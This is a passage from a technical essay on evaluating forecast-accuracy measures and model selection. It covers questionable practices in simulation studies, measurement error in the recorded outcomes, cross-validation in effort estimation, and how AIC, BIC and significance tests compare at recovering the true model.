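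More settings also give a researcher more results to choose from. Pawel and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the useless prediction method they invented. In their preregistered simulation, it performed almost exactly like the elastic net, the established method it modified. They then changed how the data were generated until the new method beat some competitors, removed the elastic net from the comparison, and kept only the conditions with few events per variable. They could have given a plausible excuse for each step, for example that journals want short papers, or that they had designed the method for data sets with few observations relative to the number of variables.

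Their list of questionable practices includes adding samples until the favoured method is ahead. If two measures are equally good and a researcher tests the difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of a "significant" result at some point is about 19%. Adding samples until the standard error is small enough is fine, because that rule doesn't depend on which measure is ahead.

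The other practice is to try several seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) and report the best result. Suppose two equally good measures disagree on 17.5% of samples. With 1,000 replications, the best of 20 seeds would give the favoured measure a lead of about 2.5 points on average, nearly as large as RSD's lead over SD in 2003. With 10,000 replications, the lead would be only about 0.8 points, so picking the best seed makes much less difference in large simulations.

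A researcher can mistake rerunning a simulation with a larger R and the same seed for independent confirmation of the first run. Pawel and colleagues point out that such a rerun reproduces the original samples and adds new ones.

### Reporting standards

Most published simulations don't report their Monte Carlo error. Morris and colleagues consider this and unclear descriptions of the design the two main shortcomings in reporting. In their sample of 100 medical statistics articles, 93 did not mention Monte Carlo error. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, reviewed 100 simulation studies from three psychology journals and found that many omitted the Monte Carlo uncertainty, a justification for the number of repetitions, or the code. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* adds that the omission is worst in studies with heavy computation,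 because they tend to have few repetitions.

Simulation studies can be influential. Siepe and colleagues give the example of a simulation behind the rule that logistic regression needs ten events for each variable. More than 8,000 publications cite the rule, but later researchers could not replicate the simulation.

Morris and colleagues suggest giving the largest standard error in the caption if a column of them would clutter the table, and printing no more decimal places than the error justifies. For instance, a recovery rate of 76.5% from 1,000 samples has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the last digit means very little.

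Several groups now want researchers to write down the design before they run the simulation. Siepe and colleagues published a template for this, which the Center for Open Science, an organisation that promotes transparent research, has added to its collection. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) outlines a protocol that includes the number of simulated data sets for each setting and an analysis plan that separates confirmatory analyses from the others. For a test of how often each measure picks the true model, the plan should also specify the rival models and whether the true model forecasts the mean or the median, since either choice can determine which measure performs best.

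Pawel and colleagues note that researchers can still run a simulation until they like the result and only then register the design. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, argue that preregistration helps most with mature methods and less with new ones, where early work is exploratory anyway. By that standard, a new comparison of MAPE and the squared log ratio would be a good candidate for preregistration, because both measures are well established and the main results are easy to predict.

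Independent repetition is a stronger safeguard. *Clinical Trial Simulation* recommends that a second person write the code separately before the full run. A recovery trial with fixed forecasts needs only a few dozen lines of code, so readers could write their own from the published description, provided that it gives the true model, the rivals, the error distribution and its centre, σ, n and R.

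## When the recorded outcome is itself measured with error

All the trials so far scored forecasts against the outcome itself, but real forecasters often have only an estimate of it. Statistical agencies publish an early figure for economic growth and revise it as tax returns and census data come in. Nobody observes the volatility of a share, meaning the variance of its return on a given day, so analysts estimate it from prices. Economists call such an estimate a proxy.

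A proxy adds measurement error, which is the difference between the recorded outcome and the actual one. This is separate from process noise, the σ of the earlier trials, which makes the actual outcome differ from the true model's forecast. If a firm forecasts 6,000 hours for a project that takes 7,000, the difference is process noise. If its time sheets show only 6,500, the missing 500 hours are measurement error, and the firm will score the forecast as 500 hours too low instead of 1,000.

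### How a noisy record can reverse a ranking

Suppose the true outcome is always 10. The recorded value is 8 two-thirds of the time and 14 the rest, so it is right on average. One model always forecasts 10 and the other always forecasts 8. The table gives each model's average score against the true outcome and then against the recorded value.

| Measure | 10, true outcome | 8, true outcome | 10, record | 8, record |
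|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| QLIKE | 0 | 0.0269 | 0.0366 | 0.0635 |
| Squared log ratio | 0 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
| MAE | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| MAPE | 0% | 20% | 26.2% | 14.3% |

MAE and MAPE give the better score to the model that is always wrong. MSE and QLIKE rank the models correctly and keep the gap between them exactly the same.

For squared error, the reason is a line of algebra. If z is the record and f₁ and f₂ are the forecasts, the difference between their scores is

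(f₁ − z)² − (f₂ − z)² = f₁² − f₂² − 2z(f₁ − f₂).

The z² terms cancel, leaving a difference that is linear in z. The average difference therefore depends only on the mean of the record, which equals the mean of the outcome. The measurement error raises both scores by its variance, which is 8 here.

With absolute error, |10 − z| − |8 − z| is 2 for any record z of 8 or less and −2 for any record of 10 or more. A record of 14 therefore helps the correct forecast of 10 no more than a record of 10 does, and two records of 8 outweigh it. MAPE gives low records even more weight.

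The squared log ratio picks the right model here, but the gap shrinks by a third. The forecast that minimizes it is the geometric mean of the records, 9.64, so a forecast of 9.5 would score better than the correct 10.

### Which measures are robust

*Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2007 working paper; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2011) defines a loss function as "robust" if replacing the true value with an unbiased proxy never changes the expected ranking of two forecasts. A proxy is unbiased if its expected value, given everything known when the forecasts were made, equals the true value.

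Hansen and Lunde had found a sufficient condition in 2006. A loss is robust if its second derivative with respect to the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. Any such loss has the form

L(y, f) = a(y) + b(f) + c(f) × y.

The first term is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when forecasts are compared. The rest is linear in y. For QLIKE, b(f) is ln f and c(f) is 1/f.

Patton proved a converse, that under some technical assumptions a loss is robust only if it has this form and its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the mean. Infinitely many losses qualify, but ignoring constants that don't affect rankings, MSE is the only one that depends just on the error y − f, and QLIKE is the only one that depends just on the ratio y/f. SD and RSD from the 2003 study are also robust because they rank models by squared errors, which RSD weights by amounts that don't depend on the outcome.

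The second derivative also shows the direction in which the other smooth measures err. Measurement error adds roughly half its variance times the second derivative to a forecast's expected score. For squared error, this derivative is 2 for every forecast. For the squared log ratio, the derivative grows with the forecast, so noise penalises high forecasts more and the best-scoring forecast is too low. For the squared relative error (y/f − 1)², the derivative shrinks as the forecast grows, so the best-scoring forecast is too high.

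Robustness in this sense can conflict with resistance to outliers. Patton notes that volatility researchers often turned to absolute or proportional errors because they worried that a few extreme days would dominate the MSE. But noise in the proxy can make an inferior forecast score better on those measures.

### Volatility forecasts

The simplest proxy for a day's variance is the squared return. It is unbiased if the expected return is zero, but very noisy. A better proxy is realised variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day. A share that trades for six and a half hours a day has 13 half-hourly returns or 78 five-minute returns. In a simple market where volatility is constant during the day and prices do not jump, using m returns instead of one divides the variance of the measurement error by m.

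Patton worked out which forecast gets the best expected score under each of nine loss functions. The table shows some of these forecasts as multiples of the true variance. The second column assumes fat-tailed returns (a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom), and the others assume normal returns.

| Measure | Squared return, normal | Squared return, fat tails | Half-hourly returns | Five-minute returns |
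|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared log ratio | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| MAE | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| MMER | 2.36 | 2.73 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Squared relative error | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

The values for MAE and MMER in the first column are the same as in Gneiting's simulation, where the squared normal variable was the outcome itself. Here it is only a stand-in for the variance. If we could score forecasts against the variance itself, the correct forecast would win under every measure in the table.

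MAPE isn't among the nine. With squared returns, it again rewards forecasts as close to zero as possible. Its best forecast is 0.80 times the true variance with half-hourly returns and 0.97 times with five-minute returns.

These multiples translate into recovery rates. The rates below are calculated for a case in which the true variance is 1 every day, the only rival model forecasts 0.8, and there are 100 days of normally distributed returns.

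| Measure | Squared return | Half-hourly returns |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 75% | over 99% |
| MAE | under 1% | 88% |
| Squared log ratio | under 1% | 79% |

With five-minute returns, all three measures would pick the true model almost every time, so a more accurate proxy can make up for a measure's lack of robustness. The size of the distortion depends on how accurate the proxy is. Laurent, Rombouts and Violante make the same point in *On loss functions and ranking forecasting performances of multivariate volatility models* for forecasts that cover several assets at once.

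But five-minute prices are reliable only for heavily traded assets, and real markets are more complicated than this simulated one. Patton cites simulations with a more complicated volatility process in which the biases were much larger.

Robust measures can still disagree about which forecast is better. Patton compared two simple forecasts of the volatility of IBM shares over 2,500 days. One was the average squared return over the previous 60 days, and the other was RiskMetrics, which gives recent days more weight. MSE slightly favoured the 60-day average with all four proxies, though never significantly. QLIKE favoured RiskMetrics with all four, significantly at the 5% level with the three based on intraday returns. Both measures are robust, so the proxies probably aren't why they disagreed. As in the earlier example with MSE and QLIKE, neither forecast was optimal.

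### What noise still costs a robust measure

A robust measure keeps the right expected ranking, but a noisier record makes the ranking in any one sample less reliable. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, measured this cost in a simulation. Their outcome follows

yₜ = 0.8 + 0.2yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is normal with standard deviation 1. The record adds independent normal noise to yₜ. The first forecast is the correct mean, 0.8 + 0.2yₜ₋₁, plus a random error with variance v. The second is 0.2yₜ₋₁, which is steady but always 0.8 too low. Since 0.8² = 0.64, the two forecasts have the same expected MSE when v = 0.64, and the first is better when v is smaller.

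The researchers varied v around 0.64 and tested at the 5% level whether the two forecasts were equally accurate. They used samples of 50, 100 and 500 observations, with 10,000 replications. The signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the outcome divided by the variance of the measurement error, ranged from 1/5 to infinity (no measurement error).

Hoga and Dimitriadis also shrank the difference between the forecasts as the samples grew, so that the test wouldn't become trivially easy. The largest gap in expected MSE they used is 4/√n, which is 0.57 for n = 50, 0.40 for n = 100 and 0.18 for n = 500. They plot their simulated rejection rates, which approach a theoretical curve as n grows. The table gives the theoretical rejection rates for the largest gap, and the chance that the better forecast has the lower MSE in the sample.

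| Signal-to-noise ratio | Test rejects equal accuracy | Better forecast has lower MSE |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement error | 29% | 95% |
| 5 | 25% | 93% |
| 2 | 21% | 91% |
| 1 | 17% | 88% |
| 1/2 | 13% | 84% |
| 1/5 | 9% | 76% |

When the forecasts were equally accurate, the test rejected in about 5% of samples at every noise level, as it should, so measurement error didn't add false findings under squared error. But it made real differences harder to detect. At a ratio of 1/5, the test rejected only 9% of the time, although MSE still picked the better forecast in about three samples out of four.

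The researchers then repeated the experiment with mean absolute error (MAE). MAE has the right target because all the distributions are symmetric, but it still isn't robust to error in the recorded outcome. When v is about 0.70, the two forecasts have the same expected absolute error against the true outcome. Against a recorded outcome with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the first forecast's expected absolute error is 0.0050 higher than the second's. The test therefore rejects equal accuracy too often, and does so more often as the sample grows.

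However, the bias is only about 0.4% of the average absolute error. Hoga and Dimitriadis made it visible by using samples of 5,000 to 20,000. At n = 100, ordinary sampling error in the difference would be many times larger than the bias. Even at a ratio of 1/5, the same formula gives a bias of only 0.0075. The large distortions in the volatility example come from the skewness of the squared return, so a forecaster with roughly symmetric measurement errors has much less reason to worry about MAE.

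Hoga and Dimitriadis proved that, in general, only forecasts of the mean can have a robust measure. For the median or any other quantile, a measure is guaranteed to be robust for all pairs of forecasts only if the recorded outcome has the same distribution as the true outcome. For one particular pair, it is enough for the two distributions to match between the two forecasts. They point out that this reverses the usual statistical advice that the median is safer when data contain errors. They recommend "extreme caution" with several published comparisons that used absolute error on inflation, economic growth or volatility.

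### Records that improve with time

US gross domestic product (GDP) growth is a good test because successive releases give several records of the same quarter. The first three releases for the first quarter of 2008 showed growth, but the figures available in 2020 showed a decline of almost 2.5%.

Hoga and Dimitriadis compared forecasts of the same quarter made one, two and four quarters ahead, covering 1985 to 2019. The forecasts came from a survey of private economists and from Federal Reserve staff. Forecasts made closer to the quarter should be better because they draw on more information, and they had the lower MSE in every comparison, whichever data release was used as the outcome. The evidence was stronger with the latest figures than with the first release, with a lower p-value (the probability of so large a difference if the forecasts were equally accurate) in all 12 tests.

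This agrees with the theory, but the effect is modest. Some p-values barely moved, for example from 0.127 to 0.118, and none of the 12 fell below 0.05 even with the latest data. The tests also overlap because they reuse the same quarters and forecasts. A combined measure of GDP that its developers consider more precise gave the lowest p-value in only five of 12 comparisons with two other measures.

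In finance, a proxy can be more useful than the outcome it replaces. A squared return is a valid outcome to forecast, but realised variance has the same expected value and much less noise. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) found, in simulations and with real data, that high-frequency proxies such as realised variance generally make it easier to show that one forecast dominates another.

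### When the record is biased

All these guarantees require an unbiased record. If a firm's time sheets leave out a tenth of the hours worked, MSE will favour forecasts that are a tenth too low, and more data will make it do so more reliably. Hoga and Dimitriadis couldn't check their GDP records against the truth, so they tested whether the differences between the records were predictable. Two of the 75 tests found predictable differences at the 5% level, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. Hoga and Dimitriadis acknowledge that all the records could still be wrong in the same direction, but they think this is unlikely because the methods behind them differ.

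For measures on the log scale, the sense in which the record is unbiased also matters. Suppose the squared log ratio is used to choose among Tofallis's five curves with process noise of σ = 0.3, and the hours on the time sheets are the true hours multiplied by a random factor whose log-scale standard deviation is also 0.3. If that factor has a geometric mean of 1, it only adds noise. The total σ is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, and the calculated recovery rate falls from 44% to 32%. Doubling the number of projects would restore it.

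If the factor has an arithmetic mean of 1 instead, the recorded hours are right on average, but their geometric mean is 4.4% too low. The recovery rate with 30 projects is about 29%, not much worse. But with enough projects, minimizing the squared log ratio would give an exponent of 0.93 instead of the true 0.943.

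## When the competing models must first be fitted to the data

In every trial so far, the candidate models' parameters were set in advance. A forecaster with real data must first estimate them from the same data later used to choose between the models. Random error then distorts both the parameter estimates and the accuracy scores.

A model usually looks too accurate when tested on the data it was fitted to. An extreme case is a method that forecasts a project's effort by looking up the most similar project on record. If the project itself is on record, the method finds it and gets a perfect score.

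Cross-validation avoids this by scoring each forecast on data left out of the fitting. In the leave-one-out version, the researcher removes one observation, fits every model to the rest, forecasts the missing outcome, and puts the observation back. After n rounds, each model has n forecasts, which the accuracy measure combines into one score. K-fold cross-validation removes one of K groups at a time, so it needs only K rounds.

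In this section, a "model" is a way of producing forecasts from data rather than a fixed formula. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) uses this definition and doesn't require any of the candidates to be true. A recovery trial still includes a true model, but only its form is fixed, such as effort = A × size^B, and A and B are fitted separately to each sample.

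### Regression against analogy

Myrtveit and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in 2005. They based the generator on a Finnish data set of about 40 software projects:

ln(effort) = 1.70 + 1.05 × ln(size) + u

The error u is normal with standard deviation σ = 0.79 and mean −σ²/2, so the formula without u gives the mean effort, as in the 2003 study. The researchers simulated 1,000 data sets of 40 projects each, with random project sizes between 65 and 1,814 function points. They scored two methods by leave-one-out cross-validation.

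One method was regression with the true form, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of effort and size by least squares. The other was estimation by analogy, which averages the actual efforts of the k past projects closest in size. In the Finnish data, the closest match to a new project of 1,300 function points has 1,282 function points and took 22,670 hours, so that is the forecast when k = 1. When k equals the number of projects in the data set, the forecast for any project is the overall average, 7,573 hours.

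Analogy had the better MAPE in 99.4% of the samples. Regression had the better MMER in 97.2%, MAE in 84.6%, and balanced relative error in 91.9%. Balanced relative error divides each error by the smaller of the forecast and the actual value.

Myrtveit and colleagues explain the MAPE result by the measure's bias towards low forecasts. They argue that choosing k to minimise MAPE produces a model that forecasts too low. This would be true of a method whose forecasts could be lowered freely, but analogy averages actual efforts, so for projects of similar size it forecasts the arithmetic mean whatever the value of k. Least squares on the logarithms forecasts the geometric mean, which is 27% lower at σ = 0.79. Regression therefore forecasts lower than analogy and should score better on MAPE.

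The table gives expected scores calculated from the published description. They allow for error in the fitted line and assume ten analogies about the same size as the new project.

| Measure | Regression | Analogy | More frequent winner in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 81% | 116% | analogy, 99.4% |
| MMER | 81% | 68% | regression, 97.2% |
| MAE, relative to mean effort | 58% | 65% | regression, 84.6% |
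| Balanced relative error | 120% | 140% | regression, 91.9% |

The calculation agrees with the simulation in the last two rows and contradicts it in the first two. Using more analogies doesn't remove the conflict, because analogy's expected MAPE stays above about 112%. An unreported correction that raised the regression forecasts to the mean wouldn't remove it either, because neither method would then have much of an advantage under MAPE. Accidentally swapping the MAPE and MMER results would explain all four rows, but this is a conjecture. The main finding holds either way, because MAPE and MMER pick opposite winners in nearly every sample.

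### Tuning with the scoring measure

Myrtveit and colleagues point out that analogy had an advantage under every measure. For each sample, they tried every possible k, kept the one with the best score on that measure, and compared that score with the regression's. Under MAPE, for example, they used the k that minimised MAPE, and under MAE the k that minimised MAE. The regression had only one version, whichever measure they used.

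When a method is judged by the best of many scores, its result is partly luck. Suppose five versions of a method are compared with a single rival, all six are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The best of the five will beat the rival in five samples out of six, on average. The advantage in this study was smaller, because forecasts from ten analogies and from eleven are almost the same. The researchers also tried choosing k by balanced relative error alone, regardless of which measure was then used to pick the winner. The pattern was similar but less consistent.

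Nested cross-validation removes the advantage by keeping the outcome being scored out of the tuning. After leaving out one project, the researcher runs a second cross-validation on the other 39 to choose k, and only then forecasts the missing project.

Researchers can give a method the same advantage without meaning to. Menzies and Shepperd (2012), in *Special issue on repeatable results in software engineering prediction*, note that people spend more time debugging and extending their own algorithm than one taken from the literature, which they see as one reason so many papers each report a different best method. Data preparation can matter just as much. In a comparison of 90 prediction methods on 20 data sets, a nearest-neighbour method, a form of analogy, moved from rank 12 to rank 62 when the researchers took logarithms of the data instead of sorting them into three bins.

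### One data set per study

Most of the studies that this trial imitates used a single data set. If regression wins in 84.6% of samples under MAE, two teams using MAE on separate samples from the same population will disagree about the winner 26% of the time. If one team uses MAPE and the other MMER, they will disagree roughly 97% of the time.

Menzies and Shepperd cite a review of 20 studies in which seven favoured regression, nine favoured analogy and four were undecided. Unlucky samples probably do not fully explain this split. At the rate for MAE, analogy would win about 2.5 of the 16 decided studies on average, and the chance of it winning nine or more would be about 1 in 5,000. The studies also differed in their measures, their data and how they tuned the methods, and any of these could change which method won.

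*SW Cost Estimation* (2002), a working paper on the same question, says that cross-validation with MMRE gives "completely arbitrary results" for methods like analogy. But MMRE picks the same winner in 99.4% of samples, so its choice isn't arbitrary, though it may well be wrong. "Arbitrary" fits MAE better, because its winner depends on the sample.

Myrtveit and colleagues didn't expect a different sample size to make the choice more consistent. They were probably too pessimistic about MAE. With unlimited data, regression's expected error would be 57% of mean effort and analogy's 61%, so MAE would favour regression nearly every time in a large enough sample.

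They also consider the objection that it may be reasonable to choose analogy for one sample and regression for another. They reject it because the manager's next project comes from the population, not the sample. But the manager will forecast that project with a model fitted to the sample, and the fit may be poor. The method that is better on average can therefore be the worse choice for a firm with unusual records. The trial doesn't show how often this happened, because it didn't test the fitted models on new projects.

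### When the true model forecasts worse

The same generator shows how a false model can be the better choice. We can compare the true form, effort = A × size^B, with the simpler effort = A × size. The simpler model is false because it fixes the exponent at 1 when the true value is 1.05, but it has one fewer parameter to estimate.

As in Tofallis's trial, each estimated coefficient adds σ²/n to the expected squared log error. The false model also has a bias, which adds 0.05² × V, where V = 0.573 is the variance of ln(size) when sizes are spread evenly from 65 to 1,814. For new projects with the same sizes as the old ones, the expected squared log errors with n = 40 are

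- true form: σ² × (1 + 2/n) = 0.655
- false form: σ² × (1 + 1/n) + 0.05² × V = 0.641.

Estimating the exponent adds 0.0156 to the error, while fixing it at 1 adds only 0.0014. The false form, with the exponent fixed at 1, therefore has the lower error until σ²/n falls below 0.0014, which requires about 440 projects.

These are averages, but the two forms can also be compared sample by sample. The estimated exponent has a standard error of σ/√(nV) = 0.165. The true form forecasts better only when its estimate falls between 1.00 and 1.10, where it is closer to 1.05 than 1 is. That happens in 24% of samples, so the false form forecasts better in the other 76%.

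Leave-one-out cross-validation on squared log errors picks the true form roughly when the estimated exponent is more than √2 standard errors from 1, which here means below 0.77 or above 1.23. This happens in about 18% of samples. In a recovery trial, these samples would count as successes, but in every one of them the estimate is so far from 1.05 that the false form would have forecast better.

The stakes here are low, since the two expected errors differ by only about 2%. They rise when a model has many weak predictors, because each one adds its own σ²/n. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) gives the general condition for linear regression. Dropping q predictors improves the expected forecasts if

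qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂.

The right-hand side is the total squared contribution of the dropped predictors, excluding what the remaining predictors can reproduce. In the example, the left side is 0.62 and the right side is 40 × 0.05² × 0.573 = 0.06. The simpler model is more likely to forecast better when the data are noisy, the dropped effects are small, the predictors overlap or the sample is short. The article therefore warns against inferring that the model that forecasts better is the truer one.

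Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, found the same reversal in a simulation with 100 observations and 500 repetitions. The outcome was β times a predictor, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A model without the predictor gave better forecasts when β was small enough, but the true model was clearly better from about β = 0.3. By the reasoning above, the two models should forecast equally well near β = 0.1, where β² equals σ²/n.

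Riha and colleagues recommend keeping the larger model rather than selecting the simpler one, and giving it a sensible prior, an assumption about plausible values that pulls weak estimates toward the simpler model. In their example, the true form had the best expected performance over the whole range of effects they considered, and each rule for selecting or combining models lost accuracy somewhere in the middle of that range. A good result from selection may therefore indicate that the prior was poor.

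The exponent example supports them. Moving the estimate halfway toward 1 cuts its expected squared error from 0.027 to 0.007. Fixing it at 1 cuts the error further, to 0.0025, but only because the true exponent is so close to 1. If the true exponent were 1.3, the halfway estimate would have an error of 0.029, about the same as least squares, and fixing the exponent at 1 would give 0.09.

With enough data, the true form eventually forecasts better, but cross-validation may still not pick it. Gerardos and Ronceray (2025), in *Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics*, simulated physical systems with known equations and counted how often each selection method found exactly the right terms in a large library. Sevenfold cross-validation kept adding superfluous terms. They attribute this failure to the number of possible additions, based on an analysis of AIC, an information criterion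 that fails for similar reasons. A single superfluous term improves the AIC score by chance about 16% of the time, however much data there is. With 20 independent superfluous terms, at least one would improve the score 97% of the time. These extra terms do little harm to forecasts when data are plentiful, because their estimated coefficients are close to zero.

### How often validation finds the best forecaster

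On real data, researchers can check whether validation picks the model that goes on to forecast best. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) did this in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* with 3,111 series, mostly daily ones from a forecasting competition. They used ten validation methods, each of which chose among 50 models, including random forests and neural networks with various settings, based on the first 70% of each series. The best model was the one with the lowest root mean squared error on the last 30%.

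The methods picked the best model in 7% to 10% of the series, compared with 2% for random choice. The chosen model was usually only slightly less accurate than the best one, with a median difference in error of 0.28% to 0.58%, depending on the method. In the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the median difference was about 1.2% to 2.3%. Under every method, the difference was much larger for some series.

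The worst method was a single split of the data into an earlier and a later part. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the observations and so lets a model train on observations later than those it predicts, had a median loss only 0.04 points above that of the best methods.

A rate of 7% to 10% is not as bad as it sounds, partly because of how the study defines "best". Many of the 50 models are variants of the same algorithm, so luck in the final 30% of a series can decide which of several near-equals comes first. Even a forecaster who knew every model's expected error would often miss the winner. The median loss is a more useful result, although it also depends on the pool of models, since fifty models that all forecast badly could produce the same small percentages.

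Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, asked the same question about ten neural networks, each of which learns from a whole collection of series. They used 11 collections and three random seeds, and tuned the networks by nested validation. In their main test, 30% of the series appeared only at the end, as new products might in a firm's sales data. Seven validation schemes picked the best network in 15% to 36% of cases, compared with 10% for random choice.

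The schemes with the highest and lowest success rates had the same average loss, 0.019 on a scaled error of about 0.86. When the researchers made all the series available from the start, the scheme that picked the best network most often, in 45% of cases, also had the largest average loss, 0.025. Ordinary cross-validation across time picked it in only 33% of cases but had the smallest average loss, 0.012. Success rates and losses again ranked the schemes differently, but with 33 cases per scheme, these rankings could easily change if the test were repeated.

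The way a researcher splits the data can also reverse a ranking. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compares XGBoost, a machine learning method, with SARIMA, a seasonal statistical model, on air pollution in Elche. On a single split, XGBoost clearly beat a forecast of no change at every horizon. When the evaluation moved forward month by month, SARIMA outperformed XGBoost at every horizon. The study covers only one city and one pair of models, but it agrees with the poor result for single splits in the 3,111 series.

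Validation also gets harder at longer horizons. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes an open-source forecasting application, reports a test of ten models on 59 series. One step ahead, at least one of the ten beat a simple benchmark in 78% of the series, and the model picked by cross-validation did so in 69%. Twelve steps ahead, the figures were 68% and 36%, so using the benchmark without any selection would have been more accurate in most series. The gap between the two figures overstates how much a better selection method could gain, because the best of the ten was chosen in hindsight, like the best k in the analogy trial. But at twelve steps the chosen model was significantly better than the benchmark in only 8% of the series, and significantly worse in 17%.

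## Information criteria and significance tests in the same trial

Cross-validation tests each model on data that wasn't used to fit it. An information criterion uses all the data to fit each model and adds a penalty for its parameters. Some forecasters also use a significance test, keeping a simple model unless another is significantly more accurate. A recovery trial can compare all three because each is a rule for choosing a model.

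### Fit plus a penalty

The two best-known criteria are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Schwarz or Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a regression with normal errors, Hacker and Hatemi-J (2018), in *Model Selection in Time Series Analysis*, give formulas that are equivalent to

- AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k
- BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

where RSS is the sum of squared errors on the data used for fitting and k is the number of estimated coefficients. The lowest value wins. An extra coefficient can never raise the RSS, so without a penalty the largest model would always win. With 100 observations, an extra coefficient must cut the RSS by 2.0% to lower the AIC and by 4.5% to lower the BIC.

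Using AIC or BIC to decide whether to keep a coefficient is nearly the same as testing its t statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. AIC keeps the coefficient if |t| is above √2, and BIC keeps it if |t| is above √(ln n), where n is the sample size. AIC therefore has a 16% chance of keeping a superfluous coefficient, whatever the sample size. For BIC the chance is 5% at n = 50, 3% at n = 100 and less than 1% at n = 1,000. Statisticians call BIC consistent because, if the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, the chance of picking it approaches 100% as n grows.

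The penalties in AIC and BIC affect which model is picked only if the candidates have different numbers of fitted coefficients. Tofallis's five curves have no fitted coefficients, so AIC and BIC, calculated on the logarithms, would both pick the same curve as the squared log ratio in every sample.

Out-of-sample error also contains an implicit penalty for extra coefficients. Suppose a forecaster refits each model after every observation, forecasts the next one, and starts summing the squared errors after a share δ of the n observations. An unnecessary coefficient adds about σ²/i to the expected squared error of the forecast made after i observations, so it adds about σ² ln(1/δ) to the expected total.

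Ing (2007), in *Accumulated Prediction Errors, Information Criteria and Optimal Forecasting for Autoregressive Time Series*, turned this into an equivalence. An autoregression forecasts a series from its own recent values, and its order is the number of past values it uses. Under some technical conditions, choosing the order by accumulated squared error gives about the same forecast accuracy in large samples as an information criterion with a penalty per coefficient of

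1 + ln(1/δ)/(1 − δ).

By choosing where to split the data, a forecaster also chooses how heavily to penalise complexity. If the forecasts start halfway through the sample, the penalty is 2.4, close to AIC's 2. If they start after a tenth of the sample, the penalty is 3.6, and if they start almost immediately, the penalty is close to BIC's ln n.

### A coefficient that grows from nothing

In the simulation by Riha and colleagues, one model included a predictor with coefficient β and the other left it out. The table shows how often each rule would pick the model with the predictor if n = 100 and the predictor and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. These rates were calculated from the thresholds for t.

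| True β | AIC | Significance test at 5% | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 52% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| 0.4 | over 99% | 98% | 97% |

Including the predictor is a mistake in the first row and correct in the others, so AIC has the best recovery rate whenever the larger model is true, and BIC does whenever the smaller one is. A researcher who tested only one kind of generator could make either rule look superior, just as one who included only rival models with high forecasts could make MAPE look infallible.

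Below β = 0.1, where the model without the predictor forecasts better on average, BIC's many "failures" are mostly good for the forecasts.

Hacker and Hatemi-J ran a much larger comparison of this type. They simulated two series, Y and Z, and asked whether Y depends on the level of Z, only on its changes, on some mixture, or not at all. They used the criteria to choose among 34 equations and compared the results with those from a flow chart of significance tests of the kind econometricians use. The flow chart starts by testing whether each series has a unit root, meaning that shocks to it never fade, and the result determines which tests come next.

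Minimising an information criterion often beat the flow chart at finding the true equation, identifying the right type of relation, and forecasting.

One likely reason is that errors accumulate over a chain of tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level would all give the right answer only 81% of the time, even if every null hypothesis were true. Hacker and Hatemi-J call their flow chart a caricature, since econometricians also look at the raw data and the residuals. The result is therefore stronger evidence against mechanical testing than against careful analysts who use tests.

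### A rival that closes in as the sample grows

More data should make the true model easier to find, but there is a case in which BIC finds it less often. Tao and Yu (2018), in *Model Selection for Explosive Models*, studied series of the form

Xₜ = ρXₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where uₜ is random noise. If ρ = 1, the series is a random walk, the simplest series with a unit root, and there is no coefficient to estimate. If ρ is above 1, the series is explosive, as asset prices may be during a bubble, and ρ counts as one coefficient. The table summarises what they proved about the choice between these two models as n grows, when least squares estimates ρ.

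| True series | ρ | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit root | 1 | sometimes wrong, however large n is | recovery approaches 100% |
| Near unit root | 1 + c/n | sometimes right, however large n is | recovery approaches 0% |
| Mildly explosive | 1 + n^α/n, with α between 0 and 1 | recovery approaches 100% | recovery approaches 100% |
| Explosive | fixed above 1 | recovery approaches 100% | recovery approaches 100% |

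In the second row, the true model gets closer to the rival model as the sample grows. With c = 1, ρ is 1.01 at n = 100 and 1.001 at n = 1,000. In both cases, an early shock has grown by a factor of about e^c, or 2.7, by the end of the sample, so the longer series contains no stronger evidence of explosive growth. BIC requires an improvement in fit of ln n, which keeps rising with the sample size, while AIC always requires 2.

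The regression example shows how fast this happens. If β shrinks as 3/√n, its t statistic is centred on 3 at every sample size.

| n | True β | AIC picks the true model | BIC picks the true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 94% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 94% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 94% | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 94% | 24% |

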